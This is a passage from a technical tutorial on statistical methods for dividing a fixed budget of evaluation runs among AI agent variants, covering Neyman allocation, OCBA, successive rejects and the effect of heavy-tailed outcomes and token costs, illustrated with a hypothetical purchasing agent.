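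| Design | Can outcomes drift? | Main condition | Relative loss shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neopane and colleagues, 2024 | No | Outcomes between 0 and 1 | log *N*/*N*, relative to the best Horvitz–Thompson estimate |
| Neopane and colleagues, 2025 | No | Constant means and variances | log *N*/*N*, relative to the best estimate of any kind |
| Noarov and colleagues | Yes | Known minimum size of outcomes | Nearly log *N*/*N* |
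| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Limits on extreme outcomes and task data | 1/√*N* |

These algorithms can improve little for a team with 1,000 runs. If outcomes are roughly normal, a pilot with 50 runs each of A and D already brings the expected loss below 0.5%. The choice of algorithm also matters less as runs accumulate. *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* (2026) simulates three designs on treatments with success rates of 50%, 60% and 80%, and the designs behave almost identically in the later stages. The ideal shares for these treatments are 36%, 35% and 29%, so equal allocation would also have done well.

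### A pass/fail pilot with no failures

If a variant passes all 20 of its pilot runs, its estimated variance is zero and the Neyman formula gives it no further runs. A variant with a true pass rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all 20, and one with a rate of 99% has an 82% chance. Yamin proves that because of such cases, the expected loss from following pilot estimates has no upper limit, whatever the size of the pilot. In simulations based on four field experiments, with a pilot of 30, the average loss was infinite in six of nine settings.

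A simple remedy is to add *pseudo-counts*, one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, to every variant before calculating its SD. Twenty passes out of 20 become 21 out of 22, which gives an SD of √(21/22 × 1/22) = 0.21. If the other variant passed 10 of its 20 runs, its SD is 0.5, and the first variant gets 29% of the total. That share is almost ideal if the first variant's true pass rate is 95%. If the true rate is 99%, the variance is about 8% above the minimum, compared with 45% for an equal split. The team should use the pseudo-counts only to allocate runs and leave them out of the pass rates it reports.

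Yamin's own remedy replaces each estimated SD with the midpoint of a confidence interval for that SD. For 20 passes out of 20, a 95% interval for the SD runs from 0 to 0.37, so the midpoint is 0.19, close to the pseudo-count result. In the simulations, this rule's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an allocation that ignored the pilot. Calculating the intervals requires either a known range for the outcomes or a limit on how heavy their tails are.

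### Parallel batches and changing services

Agent runs can take hours, so teams usually start many at once and can't update the allocation after each one. After each batch, it is better to calculate new targets for the whole budget and divide the next batch according to how far each variant is below its target. Using the interval-width rule to give each whole batch to the variant with the widest interval gives that variant too many runs. After 20 runs of each variant, for example, a batch of 100 would all go to E, although E needs only about 16 more runs before its interval is as narrow as C's.

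Updating the allocation in batches loses little precision. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) analyses designs that re-estimate the SDs after every batch and shows that, as the experiment grows, the total loss from imperfect allocations becomes negligible compared with the variance. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Li, Simchi-Levi and Zhao that a few updates are enough for the relative loss to vanish.

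The team should wait for every run in a batch to finish before it updates the allocation. The runs that finish first may be the ones where the agent gave up early or found an easy bargain. If the team updated halfway through, it would estimate E's SD mostly from short runs and miss the large orders that make E so variable.

Batches also help when a hosted model changes during the experiment, as long as the team includes baseline runs in each batch and randomises the run order, as described earlier. Such changes can also distort the SDs. If all outcomes drop by $20 halfway through the experiment, an SD calculated over the whole period includes that drop as scatter between runs. This would double D's apparent variance but raise E's by only 6%. The team can avoid this by measuring each run's deviation from its variant's average in the same batch.

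### Choosing the pilot size and a minimum share

A larger pilot gives better SD estimates but leaves fewer runs to reallocate. For two variants and a budget of *N* runs, Yamin shows that a pilot of about *N*^(2/3) runs in total, followed by the midpoint rule, is within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance. That is 100 runs for a budget of 1,000 and about 460 for a budget of 10,000.

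The purchasing team can use the same figure, which gives 20 runs per variant. Pilot runs count towards the final averages, so they are wasted only if a variant gets more of them than its final target. The smallest target in any of the plans for comparing variants with A was 24, for D, so a pilot of 20 runs per variant wastes none. With a total budget of 200 runs, the formula would give just seven runs per variant and SD estimates with a typical error of 29%. A team with that budget should stay close to equal allocation unless it has SDs from earlier tests.

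Giving every variant a minimum share of the runs protects against a misleading pilot. A reasonable minimum is a quarter of an equal share, or 50 runs per variant here. The plan with the lowest total variance already gives D 71 runs, so the minimum doesn't change it. In the plan that focuses on the least precise difference, the minimum raises D from 24 runs to 50 and increases the variance of that difference by less than 3%.

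For well-behaved outcomes, the team can start with 20 runs of each variant, update the run targets after each of two or three later batches, and give every variant at least 50 runs in total. This assumes that 20 runs show most of a variant's scatter, which is false if much of the scatter comes from rare, very large losses.

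## Allocating runs to pick the best variant

A team that will ship one variant and discard the rest only needs to know which variant has the highest mean, not the precise difference between every pair, so it should avoid runs that can't change the choice. Chen's *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation (OCBA) for Efficient Simulation-based Decision Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with five simulated systems after a first batch of runs. If the confidence intervals of two systems are clearly better than those of the other three, only those two need more runs. Usually the intervals overlap, so the team needs a formula to divide the runs.

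In the purchasing example, C is the best variant, with a true mean of $66. It beats E by $3, B by $4, A by $6 and D by $8. The baseline, A, is now treated like any other variant. The team wants to minimise the probability of incorrect selection, the chance that some variant other than C has the highest observed average at the end.

### Deriving OCBA

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation*, derive OCBA from an upper bound on this probability. Let *b* be the best variant and δᵢ the amount by which variant *i* trails it. If the averages follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, then

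chance that *i*'s average ends up above *b*'s = Φ(−δᵢ / SEᵢ), where SEᵢ² = σ_b²/*n*_b + σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and SD 1 falls below *x*. The team picks the wrong variant if at least one rival overtakes *b*. The chance of this is at most the sum of each rival's chance of overtaking *b*, and OCBA minimises that sum.

Let *g*ᵢ be the rate at which rival *i*'s term in the sum grows with SEᵢ². One more run of *i* lowers only its own term, by about *g*ᵢσᵢ²/*n*ᵢ². One more run of *b* lowers every term, by a total of σ_b²/*n*_b² times the sum of all the *g*ᵢ. As in the earlier derivations, all these reductions have the same value λ at the best allocation. For the rivals this means *g*ᵢ = λ*n*ᵢ²/σᵢ². Inserting that into the condition for *b* gives the first OCBA formula:

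*n*_b = σ_b × √(sum over rivals of *n*ᵢ²/σᵢ²)

The second formula requires two approximations. Φ(−*x*) falls roughly like e^(−*x*²/2), so with a large budget the rival with the smallest δᵢ/SEᵢ accounts for nearly the whole sum. The best allocation then makes this ratio the same for every rival. If *b* also has far more runs than any rival, its own error hardly matters, and the ratio depends only on *n*ᵢδᵢ²/σᵢ². Setting this equal for all rivals gives

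*n*ᵢ / *n*ⱼ = (σᵢ/δᵢ)² / (σⱼ/δⱼ)²

A rival therefore needs four times as many runs if its SD is twice as large or if its gap to the best variant is half as large.

In the example, (σ/δ)² is 11.1 for A, 25 for B, 1.6 for D and 177.8 for E, and the first formula gives 139.6 for C. With 1,000 runs, A gets 31, B 70, C 393, D 4 and E 501. (The total is 999 because of rounding.)

### The sequential algorithm

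In practice the team has to estimate the means as well as the SDs as it goes:

1. Run every variant equally often, for example 20 times.
2. Compute each variant's average and SD, and treat the variant with the highest average as *b*.
3. Put the estimated SDs and gaps into the two formulas to get each variant's share.
4. Multiply the shares by the number of runs done so far plus one, and give the next run to the variant furthest below its target.
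5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget is used up, and pick the variant with the highest average.

A team that works in batches can divide each batch as described earlier. If the variants are tested on the same tasks, the team needs the version of OCBA for correlated results.

This algorithm's weak point is its reliance on estimated gaps. After 20 runs of each variant, E's average is ahead of C's about 39% of the time. Confusing these two does little harm because together they get most of the runs whichever is ahead. An unlucky start for C does more harm. If its first 20 runs average $55 (the chance of an average that low or lower is about 5%) and the other averages are exactly right, E looks best, C appears to trail it by $8, and the formulas give C only 11 of the 1,000 runs. C already has 20, so it gets no more, and its average stays too low. It would get new runs only once the total passed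 about 1,800.

### Choosing well and estimating well

An allocation that is good for picking the best variant can be poor for estimating how much variants differ. OCBA's allocation reduces the standard error of C minus E, the closest comparison, from 3.54 under equal allocation to 2.34. But it raises the standard error of C minus A from 2.55 to 3.88, and that of D minus A from 1.58 to about 6. If the team later wanted to report how much the new prompt improved on the current agent, its 95% interval would extend $7.60 either way, more than the true gain of $6.

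The winner's average also tends to be too high, because luck helps a variant win. With 200 runs each, when E's average beats C's, it overstates E's true mean by about $3.20. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a system that searches for network conditions in which internet protocols perform badly. The system at first returned the condition with the highest observed score, but that condition scored much lower on average when tested again. A team that wants an unbiased figure for the chosen variant should make fresh runs after choosing it.

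OCBA is no better at picking C in the purchasing example. The table assumes that the averages follow a bell curve and that each plan uses the true means and SDs.

| Plan | Runs for A, B, C, D, E | Wrong choice with 1,000 runs | Wrong choice with 5,000 runs in the same proportions | Total variance of differences from A with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 22% | 2.9% | 23.0 |
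| Interval-width rule, applied to averages | 118, 118, 265, 29, 471 | 16% | 0.5% | 27.2 |
| OCBA | 31, 70, 393, 4, 501 | 24% | 0.3% | 85.0 |
| Cao and colleagues' rule for 1,000 runs | 71, 130, 379, 14, 406 | 16% | 0.4% | 38.9 |

OCBA does badly with 1,000 runs because neither of its approximations holds. C gets fewer runs than E, whereas OCBA assumes it gets far more. The budget is also too small for the closest rival to account for nearly all the risk. D gets only four runs, so its average would beat C's about 6% of the time, which almost never happens under equal allocation. A pilot of 20 runs per variant would prevent this mistake. With 5,000 runs, the weaker variants get enough runs to be ruled out, and OCBA makes about a ninth as many wrong choices as equal allocation.

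Cao and colleagues show that the best allocation depends strongly on the budget. They searched for the best fixed shares of runs for three designs, each with an SD of 6, and with means of 1, 2 and 3, where the lowest mean is best. With 500 runs, the best design should get 44%, the next 40% and the worst 17%, fairly close to the 45%, 44% and 11% given by OCBA. With 50 runs, the shares are 32%, 36% and 32%. With 20 runs, the best design should get only 10% and the worst 55%. With so few runs the choice is mostly luck, and the best design's average over only two runs varies so widely that it often comes out lowest.

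Their own rule keeps a term that OCBA drops, so its shares depend on the budget. Compared with OCBA, it gives fewer runs to variants that are hard to distinguish from the best and more to those that are easy. The difference disappears as the budget grows. For the purchasing team's 1,000 runs, it lowers the chance of a wrong choice from 24% to 16%.

The interval-width rule does about as well here, but only because the noisiest variant is also the closest rival. If E's true mean were $43, the rule would still give E 471 runs, and the team would choose wrongly about 7% of the time, slightly more often than under equal allocation. Under OCBA, E would get 37 runs and the team would choose wrongly at most 1.6% of the time.

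### The large-deviations account

OCBA's derivation assumes that averages follow a bell curve. In *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, Glynn and Juneja (2004) found the best allocation for a much wider range of outcome distributions. They used large-deviations theory, which studies how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks as observations accumulate.

Suppose variant *i* gets a share *w*ᵢ of *N* runs. The chance that its average ends up near some value *x* is roughly e^(−*N* *w*ᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*)). The function *I*ᵢ(*x*) is zero at the true mean and grows with distance from it. For normal outcomes it is (*x* − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²). A rival can overtake the best variant only if their two averages meet somewhere, and they are most likely to meet where the combined exponent is smallest. The chance that rival *i* overtakes *b* therefore shrinks like e^(−*N* *G*ᵢ), where

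*G*ᵢ = minimum over *x* of [*w*_b *I*_b(*x*) + *w*ᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*)]

For normal outcomes, *G*ᵢ is δᵢ² / (2(σ_b²/*w*_b + σᵢ²/*w*ᵢ)). With a large enough budget, the rival with the smallest *G*ᵢ accounts for almost all wrong choices. The best allocation maximizes this smallest value, which requires all the *G*ᵢ to be equal. For normal outcomes, the first OCBA formula must also hold. With two variants, the result is Neyman allocation, and with more, OCBA's second formula approximates the exact condition.

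The exact solution for the purchasing agent is 21 runs of A, 55 of B, 400 of C, 3 of D and 520 of E. With 1,000 runs, this allocation would pick the wrong variant about 31% of the time, more often than any plan in the table. The theory applies when *N* times the smallest *G*ᵢ is much greater than 1, but here that product is only 0.36 under equal allocation and 0.85 under the exact solution. The exact solution would beat OCBA's approximation only with a budget above about 50,000 runs, at which point both would almost never pick the wrong variant. A team can estimate *N* times the smallest *G*ᵢ from its pilot, and if the result is below 1, it should avoid these extreme allocations.

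Large-deviations theory is more useful for pass/fail tests, where formulas that assume normally distributed data can be misleading. Glynn and Juneja calculated the best share of runs to give each variant when looking for the lowest of three rates. For rates of 92%, 99% and 99%, the lowest should get 49% of the runs, but the normal formula gives it 66%. For rates of 50%, 60% and 60%, the two methods agree almost exactly. Averaging runs in batches makes the data look more normal but doesn't fix the formula's error, because batching multiplies all the exponents by the same factor and so leaves the best shares unchanged.

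They also give a guarantee for pass/fail outcomes under equal allocation. If the best of *K* variants leads every other by at least δ, the chance of a wrong choice is at most ε once the total number of runs reaches

*K* × ln((*K* − 1)/ε) / −ln(1 − δ²)

For five variants and a 5% risk, this is about 2,180 runs if the lead is at least 10 percentage points and about 540 if it is at least 20.

### What no adaptive procedure can achieve

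Calculating Glynn and Juneja's best allocation requires knowing the variants' true means and distributions. Many procedures estimate this allocation and adjust the runs so that each variant's share approaches the ideal. Researchers long hoped that such a procedure could reduce errors as fast as using the ideal shares from the start.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proved that this is impossible for three or more variants. The proof covers common families with one unknown parameter, including pass/fail outcomes and normal outcomes with a shared, known variance. For every adaptive procedure there is at least one problem on which the error exponent is at most

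1 / (1 + sum from *j* = 3 to *K* of 1/(1 + √(*j* − 1))²)

times the exponent of the all-knowing fixed allocation. For five variants this is 0.71, so on that problem the procedure needs at least 42% more runs to reach the same very small error probability.

The proof starts from one set of means and changes it in several ways, each making a different variant the best. Distinguishing the original problem from a changed one requires many runs of the variants whose means differ. The procedure has no advance information about which change it has to detect, so runs used to guard against one mistake are unavailable to guard against another. The result doesn't show how common such problems are, and an adaptive procedure may do much better on any particular problem.

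The theorem leaves open whether a procedure that approaches the ideal shares at least reduces errors exponentially, as equal allocation does for all the outcome types considered here. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, a draft dated December 2, proved that such a procedure often cannot. They consider *consistent* procedures, whose chance of picking the best variant approaches 100% as the budget grows, and require that the shares approach the ideal ones on every problem of the given type. For normal outcomes with unknown variances, the error probability of every such procedure falls more slowly than any exponential.

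The reason is that the ideal allocation gives very few runs to a variant that hardly varies. D is really the worst variant, but consider a hypothetical case in which it is the best and its outcomes have a tiny SD, *s*. In that case, D's ideal share of runs shrinks in proportion to *s*, while the evidence from each of its runs grows only like ln(1/*s*), so the total evidence separating the two cases shrinks towards zero as *s* does. A consistent procedure must pick D in the hypothetical case. With so little evidence to separate the cases, it will also sometimes pick D in the real one, after a few runs that happen to be high and close together. Equal allocation avoids this because D keeps getting new runs whatever its early results are.

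The table shows when a consistent procedure that approaches the ideal shares can still reduce errors exponentially.

| Outcomes | Two variants | Three or more, all means different | Three or more, with a tie among the inferior ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known variances | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Normal, unknown variances | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exponential | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
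| Pass/fail | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

AI teams nearly always face the impossible cases, because their outcomes are pass/fail or their variances are unknown. The remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the budget for equal allocation. Li and Wan prove that this restores exponential decay for normal outcomes. With three or more variants, it also beats pure equal allocation if the share left for adaptive runs is small enough. That limit depends on the unknown means, so a team can't calculate it in advance.

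Simulations to test the theory used normal outcomes with a variance of 0.5, budgets of 50 to 2,400 runs, and 200,000 simulated experiments for each estimate. They compared a version of OCBA that used the exact ideal shares with two other procedures that approach the same shares. Each procedure began with two runs per variant. When the variances had to be estimated, the error exponents per run fell close to zero in all three test problems. When the variances were known, the exponents stayed positive for two variants and for three with different means, but fell towards zero when two inferior variants were tied.

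Li and Wan then reserved half the budget for equal allocation in the problem with means of 1, 0 and −0.5. With 2,400 runs, the exponent was about 0.21 for all three procedures, compared with 0.17 for equal allocation and 0.22 for the all-knowing allocation. A procedure with an exponent of 0.21 would reach the same error probability as equal allocation with about a fifth fewer runs. But this problem is far easier than most comparisons of AI variants. With an exponent of 0.17, equal allocation would have an error probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁷ after 2,400 runs. The tests are good evidence that two initial runs are too few, but they don't show how much a team would gain when its error probability is still 10% or 20%.

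The same plan works in the harder purchasing example. If the team gives each variant 100 runs and uses the other 500 to move towards the OCBA targets, it runs A, B and D 100 times each, C 296 times and E 404 times. With the true means and SDs, it would choose wrongly 17% of the time, compared with 24% for pure OCBA. The total variance of the differences from A would be 28.0 instead of 85.0, so the team could still report useful estimates.

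### Small pilots and small budgets

Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of Heavy Tails on Simulation-Based Ordinal Optimization*, had already found that OCBA lost to equal allocation when the pilot was small. Their paper is mainly about heavy-tailed outcomes, but they started with five normally distributed systems, which had an SD of 1 and means of 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The lowest mean was best, and the total budget went up to 700 runs. When OCBA used the true means to allocate runs, it made fewer wrong choices than equal allocation, and its advantage grew with the budget.

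When the means were estimated, the results depended on the size of the pilot. After a pilot of 50 runs, or ten per system, OCBA did worse than equal allocation as the budget grew. After a pilot of 150 runs, it did almost as well as it did with the true means. A version of Glynn and Juneja's method showed the same pattern, as did both methods on exponential outcomes. Broadie and colleagues note that OCBA's developers recommended using about 10% of the budget for the pilot. In these tests, 50 runs were 7% of the largest budget and 150 were 21%, so a team should probably use more than 10%.

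Chen reports tests in which OCBA matched the quality of other simulations with a tenth of the effort. Savings that large are plausible when many systems are clearly inferior and there are enough runs to identify them, but a team with five similar variants shouldn't expect to save that much.

OCBA has a different problem when there are many candidates and few runs for each, because it needs at least two runs per candidate to estimate a variance. Ahmed and colleagues simulated 50 candidates with normal outcomes and true means drawn at random between 0 and 100. They gave each method the same budget and recorded the true mean of the candidate it picked, averaged over 2,000 trials. Below 100 runs, too few for two per candidate, OCBA did very badly and got worse as the budget grew. It improved quickly from 100 runs on, and near 250 runs it was the second-best of the practical methods.

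The best method at these budgets was a simple elimination procedure. It runs every candidate once, discards the half with the lowest averages, and repeats this until at most five remain. It then divides the remaining runs among those. The procedure needs no variance estimate and quickly stops running candidates that are far behind. But early elimination is fairly safe here because the candidates' means range widely. If they were as close together as those of the purchasing variants, one run each would often eliminate the best candidate.

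### Successive rejects

*Successive rejects*, which Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2010, is a more cautious elimination method from bandit theory. With *K* variants, it divides the budget into *K* − 1 phases. In each phase it runs all remaining variants equally often, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest average over all its runs so far. By the end of phase *k*, each remaining variant has had about

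(*N* − *K*) / (*L* × (*K* + 1 − *k*)) runs, where *L* = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*

For five variants and 1,000 runs, *L* is 1.78. The method drops one variant after it has had 112 runs, a second after 140, and a third after 186. The last two get 279 runs each. In the purchasing example, the last two would usually be C and E. With 279 runs each, E's average would be ahead of C's about 16% of the time, compared with 20% under equal allocation.

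Successive rejects comes with a guarantee for any outcomes between 0 and 1. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, state that its chance of a wrong choice is at most

*K*(*K* − 1)/2 × e^(−(*N* − *K*) / (ln(2*K*) × *H*₂))

where *H*₂ measures the difficulty of the problem. To calculate it, rank the variants by their true means, divide each inferior variant's rank by the square of its gap to the best, and take the largest result. They also prove that, unless the experimenter knows how difficult the problem is, no method can avoid a factor of about ln *K* in the exponent on every problem. In this worst-case sense successive rejects is as good as possible, apart from constant factors.

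Those constants are too large for the guarantee to help with a typical test. Suppose five variants have pass rates of 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 70%. *H*₂ is then 3/0.1² = 300, and with 1,000 runs the formula gives an upper limit above 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The method's actual error rate would be much lower.

The choice between OCBA and successive rejects depends mainly on the SDs and the number of variants. Successive rejects doesn't use the SDs, so D gets as many runs as E until one of them is dropped. It suits a team with many variants whose outcomes vary by similar amounts, as in pass/fail tests with moderate pass rates, or a team that can't spare the runs for a good pilot. It also needs only *K* − 1 decisions, which is convenient when runs take hours. But it never returns to a dropped variant, so it can't correct for an unlucky early phase.

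OCBA suits a team whose variants differ greatly in spread and whose budget is large enough to make a wrong choice unlikely. Even then, the team should divide a substantial share of its runs equally among the variants, and half is reasonable for a budget like the purchasing team's. If the leading variants are still close when the budget runs out, choosing the wrong one of them does little harm, and the team can decide on other grounds, such as the price of a run or the risk of large losses.

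## Checking for heavy tails and how they mislead the allocation

The plans above rely on the pilot capturing most of each variant's variance. But a purchasing agent may perform consistently in 99 runs and lose hundreds of dollars in the hundredth, and that one run can add more to the variance than the other 99 combined. If the pilot misses such a loss, the variant looks better and more consistent than it is, and the interval-width rule gives it too few new runs to reveal the mistake.

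### Light tails, heavy tails and the tail index

The tails of a distribution are its most extreme outcomes on either side. A distribution is *light-tailed* if the average of e^(θ*X*), where *X* is the outcome, is finite for every θ in some interval around zero, and *heavy-tailed* otherwise. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of an outcome beyond *x* falls at least as fast as an exponential as *x* becomes more extreme. Bell curves are light-tailed, and so is any distribution whose outcomes have a maximum and a minimum.

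The heavy tails that matter most here follow a power law. For large *x*, the chance of an outcome beyond *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^(−ν), where ν is the *tail index*. A smaller index means a heavier tail. If ν is 3, losses above $2,000 are an eighth as common as losses above $1,000. By contrast, in a normal distribution, outcomes more than four SDs above the mean are only about a 700th as common as outcomes more than two SDs above it.

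The tail index determines which of the usual statistics a team can rely on.

| Tail index | Variance | What happens as runs accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Infinite | The average approaches the true mean slowly, and the estimated SD keeps growing |
| Between 2 and 4 | Finite | The usual standard error is correct, but estimates of the variance are erratic |
| Above 4 | Finite | Estimates of the variance improve at the usual rate, but may still need many runs |

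With a tail index of 1.5, halving the error of an average takes eight times as many runs instead of the usual four. With an index of 3, halving the error of the average takes the usual four times as many runs, but halving the error of the estimated variance takes eight times as many.

A real agent has a spending limit or a time limit, so its outcomes can't have infinite variance. But if the limit is far beyond what 1,000 runs are likely to reach, the results look much as they would without one.

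### What still holds and what fails

The usual formula for the variance of an average holds for any outcome with a finite variance, whether or not it follows a bell curve. The derivation of Neyman allocation relies only on this formula, so the rule remains correct if the team knows the true SDs.

The trouble lies in estimating those SDs. How hard this is depends on the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher when rare, extreme outcomes supply much of the variance. The typical relative error of a variance estimated from *n* runs is about

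√((kurtosis − 1) / *n*)

For a bell curve, 32 runs bring this error down to 25%. With a kurtosis of 86, it takes about 1,400.

Rare, extreme outcomes also make normal confidence intervals unreliable. These intervals assume that the average of the runs roughly follows a bell curve and that the estimated SD is close to the true one. With such outcomes, both assumptions may hold only after thousands of runs.

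### A rare loss in the purchasing example

Variant E has a mean of $63 and an SD of $40. Until now its outcomes have been spread fairly evenly around the mean. Suppose instead that E's ordinary runs have an SD of only $10, but that in 1% of runs the agent places a large order by mistake and loses about $389 more. The variance is the same as before:

10² + 0.01 × 0.99 × 389² ≈ 1,600

The mean stays at $63 if ordinary runs average $66.90. All the earlier formulas for E's standard error therefore still hold.

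A pilot of 20 runs of E has a 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 probability of including no large loss. E then appears to have a mean of about $66.90, just above C's $66, and an SD of $10, the same as D's. The missing loss makes the estimated mean too high and the estimated SD too low, whereas the errors in these two estimates are independent when outcomes are bell-shaped.

Suppose the pilot estimates the other variants' variances correctly and the team applies the interval-width rule to the five averages. The estimated variances are 400, 400, 900, 100 and 100, so E's target is 100/1,900 of the budget, or about 53 runs instead of 471. The chance that 53 runs include no large loss is 59%, or 72% if the first 20 included none. The team would report a standard error of $1.37 for E's average, but the true figure is $5.49.

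If the pilot does include one large loss, the estimated SD jumps to about $88 and E's target to about 810 runs. A pilot of this size therefore gives an SD near $10 or of at least $88, never one near the true $40. These errors don't cancel out, because E gets many more runs after a pilot with a large loss than after one without. The extra runs dilute the effect of the large loss, but when the pilot has none, its high average goes mostly uncorrected. E's final average is therefore about $1 too high in expectation.

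The table shows how often a standard 95% interval would contain E's true mean, if its ordinary runs follow a bell curve.

| Runs of E | Chance of no large loss | Chance that the interval contains the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | about 65% |
| 53 | 59% | about 53% |
| 200 | 13% | about 86% |
| 471 | 1% | about 91% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | about 93% |

The interval does worse with 53 runs than with 20 because it is narrower but often still centred on the wrong value. The minimum of 50 runs per variant suggested earlier for well-behaved outcomes is too low here, since 50 runs miss the loss 61% of the time. A team needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once.

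The misleading pilot also affects which variant the team would choose. With 200 runs each, E's average beats C's about 20% of the time, the same as when E's outcomes followed a bell curve. But if the pilot misses the loss and the team then gives E only 53 runs, E comes out ahead about half the time. With equal allocation after the same pilot, E would come out ahead 23% of the time. OCBA, which favours apparent leaders, would give E about 246 runs and so would usually find the loss.

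Neyman allocation is again less sensitive to a bad pilot than the interval-width rule, but it can still do worse than an equal split. For comparing A and E alone, the pilot's estimates would give E a third of 1,000 runs instead of two thirds. The variance of the difference would be 5.4, compared with 4.0 for an equal split and 3.6 for the best allocation.

E's outcomes are strictly light-tailed, since the extra loss never exceeds $389, but at this budget they still cause the problems of a heavy tail. A team therefore needs to ask how much of the variance comes from outcomes so rare that they are unlikely to appear in its pilot, whether or not the tail is technically heavy.

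### Selection errors under power-law tails

With light tails, as the previous section explained, the chance of picking the wrong variant falls exponentially as the budget grows, and the allocation determines how fast. Broadie and colleagues proved that neither is true when outcomes have power-law tails on both sides. If every variant gets a fixed, positive share of *N* runs, the chance of a wrong choice falls roughly like

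*N*^−(ν_min − 1)

where ν_min is the smallest tail index among the variants. The heaviest tail sets the rate, and the allocation doesn't affect it. With an index of 3, doubling the budget cuts the error to about a quarter, whether the team divides its runs equally or 90 to 10.

The formula reflects the chance of a single extreme run. For the average of *n* runs to be off by a fixed amount δ, their sum must be off by *n*δ. Under a power law, this most likely happens because one run is off by *n*δ and the rest are ordinary. Each run has a chance of about (*n*δ)^(−ν) of being that extreme, and there are *n* runs, so the total probability is proportional to *n*^(1−ν). The proof uses a theorem about sums that requires a tail index above 2, so it covers only outcomes with finite variance.

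Broadie and colleagues tested the result on *t*-distributions, bell-shaped curves whose tail index equals their degrees-of-freedom parameter. They first compared two systems with true means of 0 and 3, dividing the runs between them in five ways, from 10:90 to 90:10. The error fell like 1/*N*² for all five splits, whether both systems had a tail index of 3 or one had 3 and the other 5.

They then tried five systems with an index of 3. OCBA reached a power-law rate when it used the true means, but it did not reach that rate when it had to estimate them. A larger pilot had fixed OCBA's performance with bell-shaped outcomes, but here it barely changed the rate. They concluded that OCBA is "not very well suited for heavy-tailed systems".

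Allocations with the same rate can still differ in their probability of a wrong choice, because the constant in front of *N*^−(ν_min − 1) depends on the shares. By the single-run argument, a variant with share *w* contributes an error proportional to *w*^(1−ν). For two variants with the same tails and an index of 3, a 10:90 split makes a wrong choice about 13 times as likely as an equal split does. The 10:90 split would need about 3.6 times as many runs to match the equal split's error probability.

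*Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization of Heavy-tailed Systems* (Blanchet, Liu and Zwart, 2008) therefore goes beyond the rate and derives sharper estimates of the error probability, which suggest precise optimal allocations when the systems have comparable tails. The single-run argument roughly shows how such an allocation differs from OCBA. If all tails are alike, minimising the sum of the error terms gives a rival with half the gap to the best system twice as many runs, whereas OCBA gives it four times as many.

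When the tails differ, Broadie and colleagues suggest giving most of the runs to the variant with the heaviest tail and dividing the rest so that every variant's error term shrinks at the same rate. In a test with tail indices of 4, 6, 3, 5 and 7, their formula gives about 84% of a 1,000-run budget to the third variant, which has the lowest index and so the heaviest tail. The rule worked well in that test after a pilot of 200 runs, but its performance depended on the pilot's size. It also requires the tail indices, which are hard to estimate from a small pilot.

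This matters mainly when wrong choices are already rare. By the theorem about sums, when an average of *n* runs is off by less than about √((ν − 2) ln *n*) standard errors, the cause is usually ordinary scatter, while larger errors usually come from one extreme run. For 200 runs and an index of 3, the boundary is about 2.3 standard errors, but C leads E by only 0.85 standard errors under equal allocation. This agrees with *Tractable Sampling Strategies for Ordinal Optimization* (Shin, Broadie and Zeevi), which suggests as a rough guide that rules using only means and variances are adequate when the gaps between means are small for the budget. At the purchasing team's budget, rare extremes do harm mainly by distorting the pilot's estimates.

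### Heavy tails in the cost of runs

The clearest evidence of extreme AI runs concerns token use rather than the quality of results. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran combinations of models and harnesses four times on each task. Mean token use exceeded the median in 89 of 90 cases, and in the three most skewed cases it was about 7 to 12 times the median. One combination was run 180 times across 45 software problems. The nine runs (5%) that used the most tokens accounted for about 83% of its total, averaging about 93 times as many tokens as the other runs.

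A pilot of 20 runs drawn at random from these would include none of the top 5% about 36% of the time. When that happened, the team would typically underestimate the average cost by a factor of more than five. The number of runs should be proportional to SD divided by the square root of cost, so this variant would get about 2.4 times too many runs relative to the others, and the team could overspend badly. Failed attempts accounted for almost all of this combination's token use, so a token limit would probably have saved a lot of money without losing many successes.

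Everyday use shows a similar pattern. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers. A session cost $9.70 on average but only $0.61 at the median, and the 99th percentile was $178. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time. Part of this spread comes from how many requests users made, since half the sessions contained a single request while a few contained more than 100. A benchmark with one fixed request per run should vary less.

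Bai and colleagues separated differences in token use between tasks from differences between repeats of the same task. Across 500 software tasks, average token use per task had a long upper tail. When a task was run four times, the highest token count was typically only about twice the lowest, although the ratio could reach 30. The tasks that used the most tokens also varied most between repeats. A pilot on a handful of tasks can therefore miss the ones that use the most tokens, even if it repeats each task many times.

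A heavy tail in cost doesn't imply one in outcomes. A pass/fail score can't have extreme values, however long the run took. In the purchasing example, cost does affect the outcome because it is included in a run's net value, but an extra $20 in run cost matters little compared with a mistaken order for $389.

### Outcomes scored in money

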